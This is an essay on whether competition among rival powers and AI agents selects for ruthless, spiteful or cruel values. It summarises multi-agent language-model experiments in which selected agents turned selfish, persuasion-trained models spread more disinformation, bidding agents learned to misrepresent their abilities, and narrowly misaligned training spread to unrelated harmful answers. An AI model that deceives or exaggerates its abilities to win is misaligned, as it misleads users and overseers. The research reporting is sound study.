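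| Correct answers, first and last round | 37%, 94% | 37%, 10% | 38%, 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312, 443 | 309, 160 | 310, 383 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final population descended from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The token market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones, but the model is much worse at long multiplication when it doesn't write out its working. By the end, agents in that market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market had instructions to double-check their calculations. Selecting for one trait also selected for another that tends to accompany it, just as a contest that rewards manipulative rulers might also produce sadistic ones. Boudry might call the agents domesticated because humans set the payment rule, but that rule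 still made the population nearly useless at its job.

The token market also eliminated almost all the variety the population started with. In eight of its ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Turnover alone doesn't explain this, since the runs without selection replaced just as many agents and kept far more founding lineages. The token market may have eliminated so many lineages because it was so hard to survive in. An agent broke even only if it used no more than 100 tokens a round, and in the last round the average agent was still using 160. In the accuracy market an agent broke even if it got 80 per cent of its answers right, so by the end most agents were making money, and more than five founders still had descendants.

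The separate runs had no contact, yet populations in the same market ended up alike. Each of the ten accuracy populations finished at least as accurate as every one of the ten token populations. A common pressure can therefore correlate rivals that never copy each other. An observer who knows that all the runs used the same market, but thinks the two markets equally likely, would give any one agent a 48 per cent chance of getting the last problem wrong. If that agent does get it wrong, the token market becomes much more likely, and the chance that an agent in another run is also wrong rises to about 85 per cent.

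Claude wrote all the reworded instructions, which may have pushed the populations in the same direction independently of the market. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent even without selection. With only ten runs this could be chance, but Claude may also tend to make instructions more careful when it rewrites them. Rival powers that used the same AI system to draft their policies might also become more alike.

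### Large groups and small ones

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that, unlike the arithmetic agents, dealt with each other. It simulated 512 people who each had an AI assistant play games for them. Each person chose one of three models and asked it for a collective or selfish strategy, which the model wrote as a short computer program. After every four games, each person looked at another person picked at random, and was more likely to copy that person's model and attitude if they had earned more. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and there were 100 runs for each game and group size.

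They used three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and shares it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster. In the shared resource game, players harvest a resource, such as a forest, that can't recover if they take too much at once. The table gives the percentage of people using collective strategies at the end, and the group's welfare on a scale from the lowest total it could have earned (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

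| Game | Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back only 2/n units in a group of n. A contributor therefore loses half a unit in a group of four, but 0.97 of a unit in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another, which Willis and colleagues think helped cooperation survive. If half the population is collective, on average one in sixteen groups of four will be entirely collective and will do well, so others will copy its members. A group of 64 would almost never be entirely collective.

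These results weaken the argument from diversification wherever powers share something that all of them can ruin, such as a climate. In these games, the average attitude itself became more selfish as the groups grew. But the assistants were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other or single out a cheat, whereas great powers can do both.

Selection also reduced variety in some of these games. There were six combinations of model and attitude, but 80 per cent of people in the collective risk game with groups of 64 ended up with the same one, a selfish strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini. More variety remained in the shared resource game.

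Cooperation did better when agents met in pairs and could respond to each other's moves. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models from three companies write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Each simulated population had 12 agents, all using strategies from the same model. Higher-scoring types left more copies, and each run continued until all 12 agents were of one type. Zúñiga Bolívar asked for the strategies in three ways and ran each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt 500 times under each set of conditions.

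The table gives the lowest and highest percentages, across the 12 combinations, of runs that ended with every agent aggressive. In the version with errors, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by its opposite.

| Starting population | By luck alone | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

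When the types started in equal numbers and agents made no errors, the most common result was cooperation in 10 of the 12 combinations and neutral strategies in the other two. Aggressive agents did badly because they earned little from each other. With GPT-5.4 Mini's basic strategies, they averaged about one point a round against any opponent, while cooperative agents earned three against each other. Errors helped the aggressive agents in every combination, perhaps because one mistaken betrayal can set off a long series of retaliations. Great powers also misread each other's actions, so the version with errors may be more realistic.

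Some of the winning agents labelled aggressive weren't very aggressive. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could criticise and rewrite its strategies, the proportion of runs in the balanced population that ended with only aggressive agents rose from 2 to 23 per cent. But the gap in cooperation rates between its cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 to 16 percentage points. The revised aggressive strategies succeeded partly by acting like the cooperative ones, so an observer who knew only which type had won would have expected harsher conduct than occurred.

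### Selection under different rules

Competition can make cooperation more common if the rules give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of language models, each told to maximize its own points, on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without added rules to encourage cooperation, the newer models almost never cooperated, while the older GPT-4o still did so about half the time in most of the games.

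The researchers then added rules that make cooperation more rewarding. One had agents play the same opponent repeatedly. Another let agents delegate their decision to a mediator, which could cooperate for them only if the others had also delegated. A third let agents sign binding contracts to transfer points to each other depending on what they did. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two betrayers get 1 each, while an agent that betrays a cooperator gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If both agents sign a contract that makes anyone who betrays a cooperator give the victim 2 points, the betrayer ends up with 1 and the victim with 2. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

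To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal numbers of the six models and let the higher-scoring ones take a larger share of the population over 1,000 steps. In the table, 0 per cent is what agents earn if they all betray each other and 100 per cent is what they earn if they all cooperate.

| Rules | Earnings before selection | Earnings after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 7% | 2% |
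| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without special rules, selection eliminated the more trusting models, such as GPT-4o, and left everyone worse off. With repeated play, a mediator or contracts, it favoured models that could work out how to benefit from cooperating. The reasons these models gave for cooperating were mostly self-interested, so selection improved conduct without requiring concern for others.

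Rival powers can use repeated play without a higher authority, but contracts and mediators have to be binding. The experiment's software guaranteed that agents kept their agreements, and great powers have no equivalent guarantee. Reputation, which states rely on heavily, was much less effective. When agents met a new opponent each round and could look up its past behaviour, they earned only 32 per cent, and this fell to 23 per cent when they could also see how its earlier opponents had behaved. The researchers couldn't test how reputation would fare under selection.

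The simulation also changed only the proportions of the six existing models. No new strategies appeared, so a more skilful cheat could not evolve and exploit the rules. Near-perfect cooperation among these six models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a population that kept gaining new strategies.

The starting population can also affect the outcome. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) in which agents decided how much to give each other, and the more successful half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and those based on GPT-4o became less so. The rules were the same for both, so rules alone may not determine which behavior selection favors.

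### Learning to win customers and votes

Competition can also change the agents that survive it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty readers simulated by a language model chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most readers preferred, and in some cases also on the readers' reasons. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

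Training made the messages slightly more successful and usually less honest. After the fuller training, readers preferred Qwen's social media posts to those of the untrained model 57.5 per cent of the time, but the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Disinformation in Llama's campaign statements rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 per cent.

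These effects are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of sales pitches. The gain in persuasiveness does seem to carry over to human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

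Dishonesty may have been a side effect of training rather than the reason for the models' success. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, winning at most 50.5 per cent of the time, but the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to at least 1.3 per cent. In other contests, deception directly helps agents win. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which agents bidding for contracts could rewrite their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

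### Games without victims

In all these experiments, the harm falls on other players, customers or readers. None includes anyone like a prisoner or a captive worker, who can suffer but has no move to make, so they can't test whether rivals will cooperate with each other while treating powerless people badly. A contract that stops two agents from cheating each other would work just as well for two slaveholders. Tewolde and colleagues point to a related danger, that agents that are good at cooperating may collude at everyone else's expense.

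The experiments also measure conduct rather than values. Willis and colleagues call a strategy selfish if someone asked a model for a selfish strategy, and Zúñiga Bolívar labels agents aggressive on the same basis. No experiment let agents accept a loss to make another suffer, with nothing to gain in return, so none can show whether competition favours cruelty for its own sake.

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way may make it behave badly in other ways too. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they trained to write insecure code also gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. If ruthlessness learned in competition carries over in the same way, a model trained to beat its rivals might also mistreat people who had no part in the contest.

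## Would convergence bring deliberate cruelty, or indifference?

A power that became ruthless by beating its rivals might mistreat outsiders because it enjoyed hurting them, or because it no longer cared what happened to them. The difference matters because only a cruel power would look for ways to cause more suffering. Most of the arguments that competition makes powers alike imply that they would become indifferent. But competition could sometimes reward a desire to hurt, and some of that desire may already exist in every society.

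### Cruelty has a price

If competition removes art and kindness because they use up resources, it should remove cruelty for the same reason. In the earlier calculation, a lineage that diverted 1 per cent of its resources almost vanished beside its rival, and the result is the same whether that 1 per cent goes to concert halls or dungeons. This supports Carlsmith's remark that sadists are not necessarily competitive.

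However, a sadistic civilisation could also put off its projects until the race for resources was over, just as a humane one might. Until then it would behave like its rivals, so competition would not remove it and nobody could recognise its sadism from its conduct. It might even have a slight advantage over the humane civilisation, which would refuse to use suffering workers even if they were the fastest way to expand. Competition should therefore eliminate impulsive cruelty much more reliably than patient cruelty.

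Indifferent powers could still cause enormous suffering through forced labour and neglect, as the European slave trade did. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists indifference and strong competitive pressure among the reasons nobody might act to prevent vast suffering, but it also suggests that a small minority who care may be enough if society makes fair compromises between different values and technology makes suffering easy to avoid. Stunning animals before slaughter is a present-day example of an easy way to reduce suffering. Intense rivalry makes even easy measures harder to agree on, because each power fears that the others won't do their share.

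David Althaus and colleagues argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that harm will probably become mainly deliberate as technology advances. Deaths from hunger and infectious disease have fallen greatly since 1800 because people wanted to prevent them and learned how. In a civilisation that could do almost anything, outcomes would depend more on what powerful agents wanted and less on accidents. But technology has increased suffering in farming. It allowed farmers to confine far more animals, and most buyers cared more about cheap meat than about how the animals lived. Technology tends to remove suffering that powerful people want to remove, and an indifferent power would remove it only if it had to give up nothing to do so.

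### If nobody is conscious

If competition eliminated consciousness, as Bostrom fears it could, it would also eliminate suffering. Carlsmith compares consciousness under such competition to holidays at a very demanding firm, which gives its staff only as much time off as keeps them productive. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might prefer a world without consciousness to most other results of unlimited competition, although it would also contain nothing good.

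It's uncertain whether competition would have this effect. The general worry is that two qualities found together in ordinary minds may no longer occur together under strong selection for only one of them. Consciousness might survive if it comes with any mind that can reflect on itself, but Carlsmith is more doubtful that pleasure would. Pain is just as hard to predict, because it may be the most efficient way to make a mind avoid damage, or a painless warning may work equally well.

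Even if competition produced unconscious workers, a cruel power's victims would not be safe. An indifferent power would have no reason to keep its workers conscious once unconscious ones were cheaper, but a sadist would insist on conscious victims because mistreating unconscious ones would not satisfy it. Replacing conscious workers could therefore remove most incidental suffering while leaving the suffering that is inflicted deliberately.

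### When it pays to hurt a rival

Competition can reward a power for hurting others even at a loss to itself. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton suggested that natural selection could favour such behaviour in small populations. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended evolutionary game theory to finite populations. The strategies that last in such populations work partly by lowering competitors' results, and this effect grows stronger as the population shrinks.

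This happens because selection depends on how well an agent does compared with its rivals. Suppose that one of n powers pays a cost c to destroy an amount d of a single rival's resources. The attacker loses c. The other n − 1 powers lose d/(n − 1) on average, since only one of them has lost anything. The attacker therefore gains on the average rival if:

d/(n − 1) > c

Suppose an attack does 10 units of damage to its victim (d) and leaves the attacker 4 units poorer (c). In a world of three powers, the attacker's two rivals lose an average of 5, so the attacker gains on them overall despite its own loss. In a world of eleven, the rivals lose an average of only 1, and the attacker falls behind. With these numbers, the attack is worthwhile only if there are two or three powers. In a larger world, most of the benefit goes to bystanders, who lose nothing.

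A world of a few great powers is therefore the dangerous case, because it offers little diversification and gives each power the strongest reason to weaken the others. Having more powers might not help if they formed two hostile alliances, because each alliance would then have only one rival to compare itself with. It also would not help against a weapon that hurt every rival equally. If each rival lost 10 and the attacker lost 4, the attacker would gain 6 relative to each of them, however many there were.

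Biologists disagree about whether to call this spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that it is extreme selfishness. They consider animals that hold much larger territories than they need. The extra space puts such an animal at a disadvantage and stops others from breeding, but its own offspring then face less competition for space, so the animal gains overall from the harm it does. In their model, true spite, which leaves an animal with fewer surviving offspring, can evolve only if the animal can pick out victims less closely related to it than the others are.

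If they are right, selection in a small population favours harm as a means of getting ahead. A power shaped by this pressure might want supremacy rather than its rivals' pain, and might leave them alone once they were no longer a threat. The condition above also counts only lost resources, so burning an empty factory meets it just as bombing a town does, but torturing a captive who owns nothing usually doesn't. Selection for spite is therefore a reason to expect more destructive wars, but only weak evidence that powers would be cruel to the helpless.

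Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, worked out what this could mean for small groups of rival states, such as the Italian city states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. In their model, states meet in pairs with a proposed division of a prize. If either state rejects its share, war becomes more likely. In a war, each side spends resources to improve its chance of taking the whole prize. Konrad and Morath compared states that simply want as much as possible with states whose way of deciding has survived selection, perhaps because governments copy whichever governments do best.

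For two equally strong states, the formulas give these results. The last row also describes what purely self-interested states would do, however many there are.

| States in the population | Smallest share a state will accept | Average gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 28% | 22% |
| Very many | 25% | 25% |

In a population of four states, a state shaped by selection turns down 30 per cent of the prize, even though it can expect only 17 per cent from a war, because the war hurts its opponent even more. If there are only two states, their spending on fighting uses up the whole prize. Real governments have aims besides outdoing their neighbours, so the pressure on them is probably much weaker. But the model shows how selection could produce states that reject a peace that would benefit both sides.

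Harmful behavior can also spread through larger populations if their members choose whom to deal with. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) simulated 50 agents that could each accept a loss to harm a partner. Harmful agents disappear from a large population when agents meet at random, but in this simulation each agent picked a partner to visit and learned from the results. All of them learned to visit peaceful agents, so harmful agents rarely met each other, while peaceful agents received visits from both types. If the harm was large enough compared with the harmful agent's own loss, harmful agents did better per encounter, and the others copied them until none were peaceful. In a simplified version of the model, a single harmful agent could take over if the harm it caused was more than three times its own loss.

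The outcome reversed when agents copied whoever had earned the most in total. Peaceful agents had more encounters, so their totals were higher, and harmful behaviour died out. Great powers seem closer to this second case, because the size of a country's army depends on its total resources, not its average gain per encounter. A government might still imitate a bully that appeared to win every dispute.

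Developers of AI systems could create the same pressure without meaning to. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues suggest that vengefulness, aggression and spite could spread among AI systems if developers select systems for how well they do relative to other agents. A tournament that keeps only the top scorer rewards an agent for lowering its opponents' scores as much as for raising its own. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether systems trained this way are more prone to conflict than systems trained only on their own results.

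### Punishment and revenge

Governments also hurt people on purpose to deter others. A punishment deters a calculating offender if its severity, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the gain from the offence. If the gain is 10 and the authorities catch half of all offenders, the punishment has to be worse than 20. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to be worse than 1,000. A power that can't watch people closely therefore has a reason to make its punishments very severe.

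England in the early nineteenth century had few professional police, and its law allowed the death penalty for more than 200 offences, many of them thefts. Parliament abolished most of these death penalties in the 1820s and 1830s, and in 1829 created a police force for London. Humane opinion also contributed to the reforms, and juries often refused to convict people who might hang for stealing. Still, the example suggests that suffering inflicted purely for deterrence can decrease when detection improves. A power that wanted only obedience would have no use for more punishment than deterrence required.

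Revenge is more worrying because competition may favour it as an end in itself. Suppose an attacker can take 5 units from a victim, and the victim can retaliate by giving up 3 more units to make the attacker lose 8. A calculating victim would accept the first loss because retaliating would only add to it, so attackers who expect this will attack. A victim that wants revenge for its own sake will retaliate anyway, which leaves the attacker 3 units worse off than if it had done nothing. Attackers who know this stay away, and the vengeful power keeps its 5 units without fighting. For the same reason, competition can favour agents that would carry out a threat to create suffering.

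Hammond and colleagues accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish cheats, but they call vengefulness a crude tool for this. A careful power would choose a punishment just large enough to deter. If it could also commit in advance to carrying it out, perhaps by handing the decision to a machine, it would gain nothing more from hatred. Less capable powers, or powers that inherited their feelings from humans, might still rely on anger.

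History suggests that people often inflict more suffering than deterrence requires. Althaus and colleagues cite the Nazi concentration camps, the Soviet Gulag and Tuol Sleng, a prison where the Khmer Rouge tortured suspected traitors in Cambodia. These places helped the regimes frighten opponents and extract confessions, but the suffering in them often seems to have exceeded what those purposes required. It's hard to tell how much of the excess came from a belief that the prisoners deserved it, and how much from sadistic guards or indifferent officials.

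### Hatred as a way to mobilise

Leaders who need people to fight may encourage them to hate the enemy, and the enemy's leaders may respond in kind. In Germany, the Communists and Nazis together won 13 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 56 per cent in 1933. Althaus and colleagues describe how each movement used the other's street violence to justify its own. In this kind of competition, each side's hatred increases the other's, so the rivals become more alike in that respect even as they come to disagree about everything else.

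Hatred can also grow when members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by taking ever more extreme positions. Althaus and colleagues call this a purity spiral. It happened during the Terror in revolutionary France and during Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who proposes a milder punishment risks looking like a traitor. The spiral can continue after the movement defeats its original enemies, because members keep widening the definition of an enemy.

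But a movement that acts on its hatred may badly weaken itself. In 1994, during a civil war against a mostly Tutsi rebel army, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government directed the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi civilians. They sent soldiers and militias against unarmed villagers while the rebels advanced, and lost the war in about a hundred days. Rivalry with the rebels had helped the extremists spread hatred, and most of their victims were already dead by the time the rebels drove them from power.

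### A survey about eternal punishment

The desire to see wicked people suffer may be fairly common even where no contest has encouraged it. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed answers from the 1,084 who met their standards for careful responses. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that if there were no hell, people should make one so that the evil would suffer terribly without end. They were also asked whether the world should have a system that caused deserving people unbearable pain forever, and whether they would create such a system if they could.

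Since people often agree with a statement without thinking about it, the researchers added two checks. They asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with answers ranging from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what proportion of humanity deserves such pain forever. The table counts only people who agreed with the item, chose "Forever" and gave a proportion of at least 1 per cent.

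| Item | United States, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create a hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| The respondent would create one | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence of what anybody would do. The respondents came from online panels that don't represent their countries. On one recruitment site, 39 per cent of American respondents said they were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent on another. People who earn money by finishing surveys quickly may have read the first item as asking only whether they disapproved of evil. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent. Most religious believers would also consider it blasphemy for humans to build a hell.

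The Pakistani results are the least reliable, because only 13 per cent of respondents there met the standards for inclusion. Of those, 51 per cent agreed that people should create a hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent passed all three tests. Across the whole survey, a stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but slightly less punitive results. Support for creating a hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism and at up to 0.37 with statements that express fanatical attitudes, so most of the variation in support had little to do with either.

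In all six countries, a sizeable minority gave these answers, despite great differences in religion and government. This suggests that powers might resemble each other even without competition, because their rulers are human. Rulers who had never met might share a readiness to believe that some people deserve unlimited pain. AI systems could acquire this readiness too. Hammond and colleagues note that models trained on human writing pick up human biases, and that a small number of similar models may end up running a very large number of agents.

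If a minority of the same known size held these values everywhere, that alone would not correlate rulers' values. But nobody knows how many of these respondents meant what they said, so if the first ruler able to build a hell did so, that would be evidence that such answers are often sincere, and a reason to fear other rulers more.

The danger depends heavily on how many people would really create eternal punishment. If 15 per cent would, there is about an 80 per cent chance that ten rulers picked at random would include at least one of them. If only one in a hundred of that 15 per cent would, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. But rulers are not picked at random, and the contests that select them may favour people more punitive than average.

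### Cruel minorities that last

Convergence on cruelty could be catastrophic long before it was complete, because a cruel power could do immense harm without conquering its rivals. Althaus and colleagues consider 1 per cent of the accessible universe enough for astronomical suffering, and that share would contain tens of millions of galaxies.

Such a minority might also be very hard to remove. A regime with advanced AI could watch everybody it ruled and crush any resistance. If its rulers could extend their lives indefinitely, their subjects could no longer hope for relief when a tyrant died. Stalin's death brought such relief to more than a million Soviet prisoners. Outsiders might decide that an invasion was not worth the losses, or that they had no right to interfere in another culture. They might doubt that digital victims could suffer at all. And a power facing another rival may want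 the cruel regime as an ally, as Britain and the United States wanted Stalin.

Competition could make rescue less likely by making the other powers indifferent. A humane majority might at least offer the cruel regime something in return for sparing its victims, but an indifferent one would have no reason to offer anything, or to accept even a small risk for people who were no use to it. The most dangerous result of convergence may be a world in which nearly every power is indifferent and a few are cruel.

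Whether the cruel powers or the indifferent ones would cause more suffering in that world depends on how useful suffering is to the indifferent ones. Suppose there are 100 equally strong powers, of which 99 are indifferent and one is cruel, and the cruel one spends half its resources on causing suffering. If each indifferent power devotes 0.1 per cent of its resources to work done by suffering minds, and the same resources cause the same amount of suffering whichever power uses them, the cruel power causes about five-sixths of the total. If each indifferent power devotes 5 per cent, the cruel power's share drops to about a tenth. But a cruel power would try to make each victim suffer as much as possible. If it caused ten times as much suffering with the same resources, it would cause about half the total even when the indifferent powers devote 5 per cent.

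## What could keep rival powers' values apart, and at what cost?

Fierce competition makes it harder for a power to stay humane without losing out to its rivals. Assadi identifies three conditions that could relieve this pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Without at least one of them, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. These conditions would make it possible to choose a future, but wouldn't ensure that anybody chooses a kind one or one with much variety.

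### Three ways to relieve the pressure

A world government could forbid practices that help a power compete but that almost everyone would regret, such as the use of suffering workers. It might form by consent, though today's international bodies have little power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from a state that seeks weapons, but it can't make the state obey. A new religion or ideology might also unite the world, and forecasters could easily miss it. In the year 600, before Islam, someone guessing who would later rule the Middle East would probably have considered only the Byzantines and the Persians.

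Conquest is the other route. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. If the country gained on everyone else by the same factor as Britain did, its share would be nearer 75 per cent, which might still be enough for conquest. The resulting world government would then have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could shape nearly all the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

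Powers could instead stay independent and agree on limits, as they have sometimes done with weapons. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots to prevent overfishing. They drew lots for starting spots, moved along one spot each day so everyone got a turn at the best ones, and policed the system themselves.

Great powers find it harder to trust each other. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed territory. The added land makes the first country stronger, so it can then demand more. Assadi considers ways round this, such as requiring both sides to deposit money that they lose if they break the treaty, or having them build robots together to enforce it. But a rival might sabotage a shared machine. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants for innocent-looking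 code to check warheads before their destruction. The winning program would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could keep its weapons and get credit for destroying fakes.

Agreement gets easier as people's values become more alike. That is awkward for anyone who hopes agreements will keep values different.

The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, requires no ruler or treaty. For a long time, the sea protected foragers on some remote islands, such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, from the spread of farming. Some Andaman Islanders still live by foraging. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies from each other even more completely.

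### The chance that all three fail

Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 50, 60 and 70 per cent. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. The actual probability could be higher, because competition might still decide the future even if one of the conditions held. For instance, a world government might not use its power, or might use it badly. To get the bound below 1 per cent, someone would need to be about 80 per cent confident at every step that the condition would hold.

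These figures assume that people survive and stay in charge. If there were a 20 per cent chance that extinction or an AI takeover came first, the bound would fall to about 17 per cent.

The bound also assumes that competition is certain to decide the future if all three conditions fail. It should be lower for anyone who thinks competition might favour cooperation or preserve variety by itself. An evolutionary future also need not be cruel. The 21 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that all powers come to share harsh values.

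### How strong defence would have to be

A defensive advantage protects a power's values only if the power can neglect competition without losing what it has. Suppose an attacker has to spend ten times as much as a defender to win. A peaceful society can then hold off an equally rich rival by spending a tenth of its resources on defence, even if the rival spends everything on attack. But if the rival invests in growth first and becomes ten times as rich as the peaceful society, that society has to spend everything on defence. A moderate advantage therefore only delays the pressure to compete, unless the rival runs out of room to grow.

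Distance might give defenders a much larger advantage. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge, who admits to not being a physicist, considers wars between civilisations that each control a galaxy. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to reach us. It would arrive without warning, but it could hit only targets whose positions the attacker had predicted, such as stars and planets. People living in scattered habitats that kept changing course would be very hard to hit.

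A missile could steer towards them, but it would also give them time to react. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. If the defenders pushed it sideways by one metre per second a thousand years before impact, it would miss by more than 30 million kilometres unless it could correct its course.

Invasion fleets have a harder task because they need to stop. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that they can't rely on finding equipment at their destination to slow them down, so they have to carry their braking fuel and accelerate that fuel too. For example, a ship travelling at half the speed of light, with exhaust that leaves its engine at a tenth of the speed of light, would need about 240 tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship.

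*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, raises nine objections to Millidge's essay. The most serious is that the essay's laser optics contain a ten-billion-fold error, though the critique accepts that the main conclusion may survive. If beams spread more than Millidge assumed, a laser in another galaxy should be weakened much more than a defender's laser close to its target. But all these arguments rely on known physics and enormous distances. Writers on military affairs disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage even in orbits near Earth. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage towards defence, while others think it lies with whoever attacks first.

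The reader of Carlsmith's talk who put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 per cent calculated that, if nobody restrained locust-like agents, the expected loss would be about 20 per cent of the future's value. This is because the agents would destroy most of that value only in the other 20 per cent of cases. Replacing the 70 per cent in the last step of Assadi's calculation with 20 per cent would lower the bound from 21 to 6 per cent.

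Both results are probably too reassuring about suffering, because the reader was estimating lost value, and a galaxy full of suffering is worse than a burnt one. Competition could also change a civilisation's values long before it had a galaxy to defend, and rivals within one galaxy would be much closer together. The reader also warns that a race to launch the first probes would favour civilisations that didn't stop to think, and that a small group might be able to set off vacuum decay. This hypothetical change in the laws of physics would spread across any border at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

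Secure borders would also protect cruel governments. The Khmer Rouge had killed well over a million people in Cambodia by December 1978, when Vietnam invaded and drove the regime from the capital in about two weeks. If Cambodia had been impossible to invade, the killing could have gone on.

### Too much competition or too much control

If defenders don't have a large advantage, somebody has to restrain competition directly. Carlsmith's examples include a ban on creating agents with locust-like values and enforced limits on space settlement, population growth, new technology and military power. Such rules would need inspectors almost everywhere, because a single forbidden lineage that escaped notice could outgrow all the rest. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because it was prophesied that they would overthrow him.

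Carlsmith sees a dilemma in how much control to impose, because too little may let ruthless or wasteful agents take over, while too much may leave the world with a tyranny or a single culture that has stopped learning. People who propose central control usually have their favourite version in mind, but they may get a much worse one. Yet someone worried about deliberate cruelty has an extra reason to want control, because it might be the only way to stop a sadist from creating minds to torture.

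An authority that could restrain every power would be a singleton, which brings back the danger that diversification was meant to avoid. The authority would have to last in order to keep competition in check, and the danger grows the longer it lasts. If the chance that a cruel faction seizes it is one in a thousand per century, the chance that this happens at least once in 100,000 years is 63 per cent. Such a regime might never fall. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its people would have no better country to compare it with.

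Even under central control, officials would still compete to run the authority, and that contest might reward the same manipulative people who do well in struggles for power now. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could suppress selection at every level, from factions to ideas, without also suppressing growth and discovery.

A civilisation that had given up competing could also lose to aliens that hadn't, though Carlsmith guesses that none are close enough to matter. Despite the risks, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on locust-like agents. Assadi suggests that coordination among many powers may be a more promising aim than a world government.

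### A limited common authority

A compromise would be an authority that enforced a few rules and otherwise left societies alone. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees security but that people hardly notice in their daily lives. The rules might not even need a central enforcer. If followers of a moral code treated each other better than they treated everyone else, outsiders would have a reason to adopt the code, and it could spread to the whole world.

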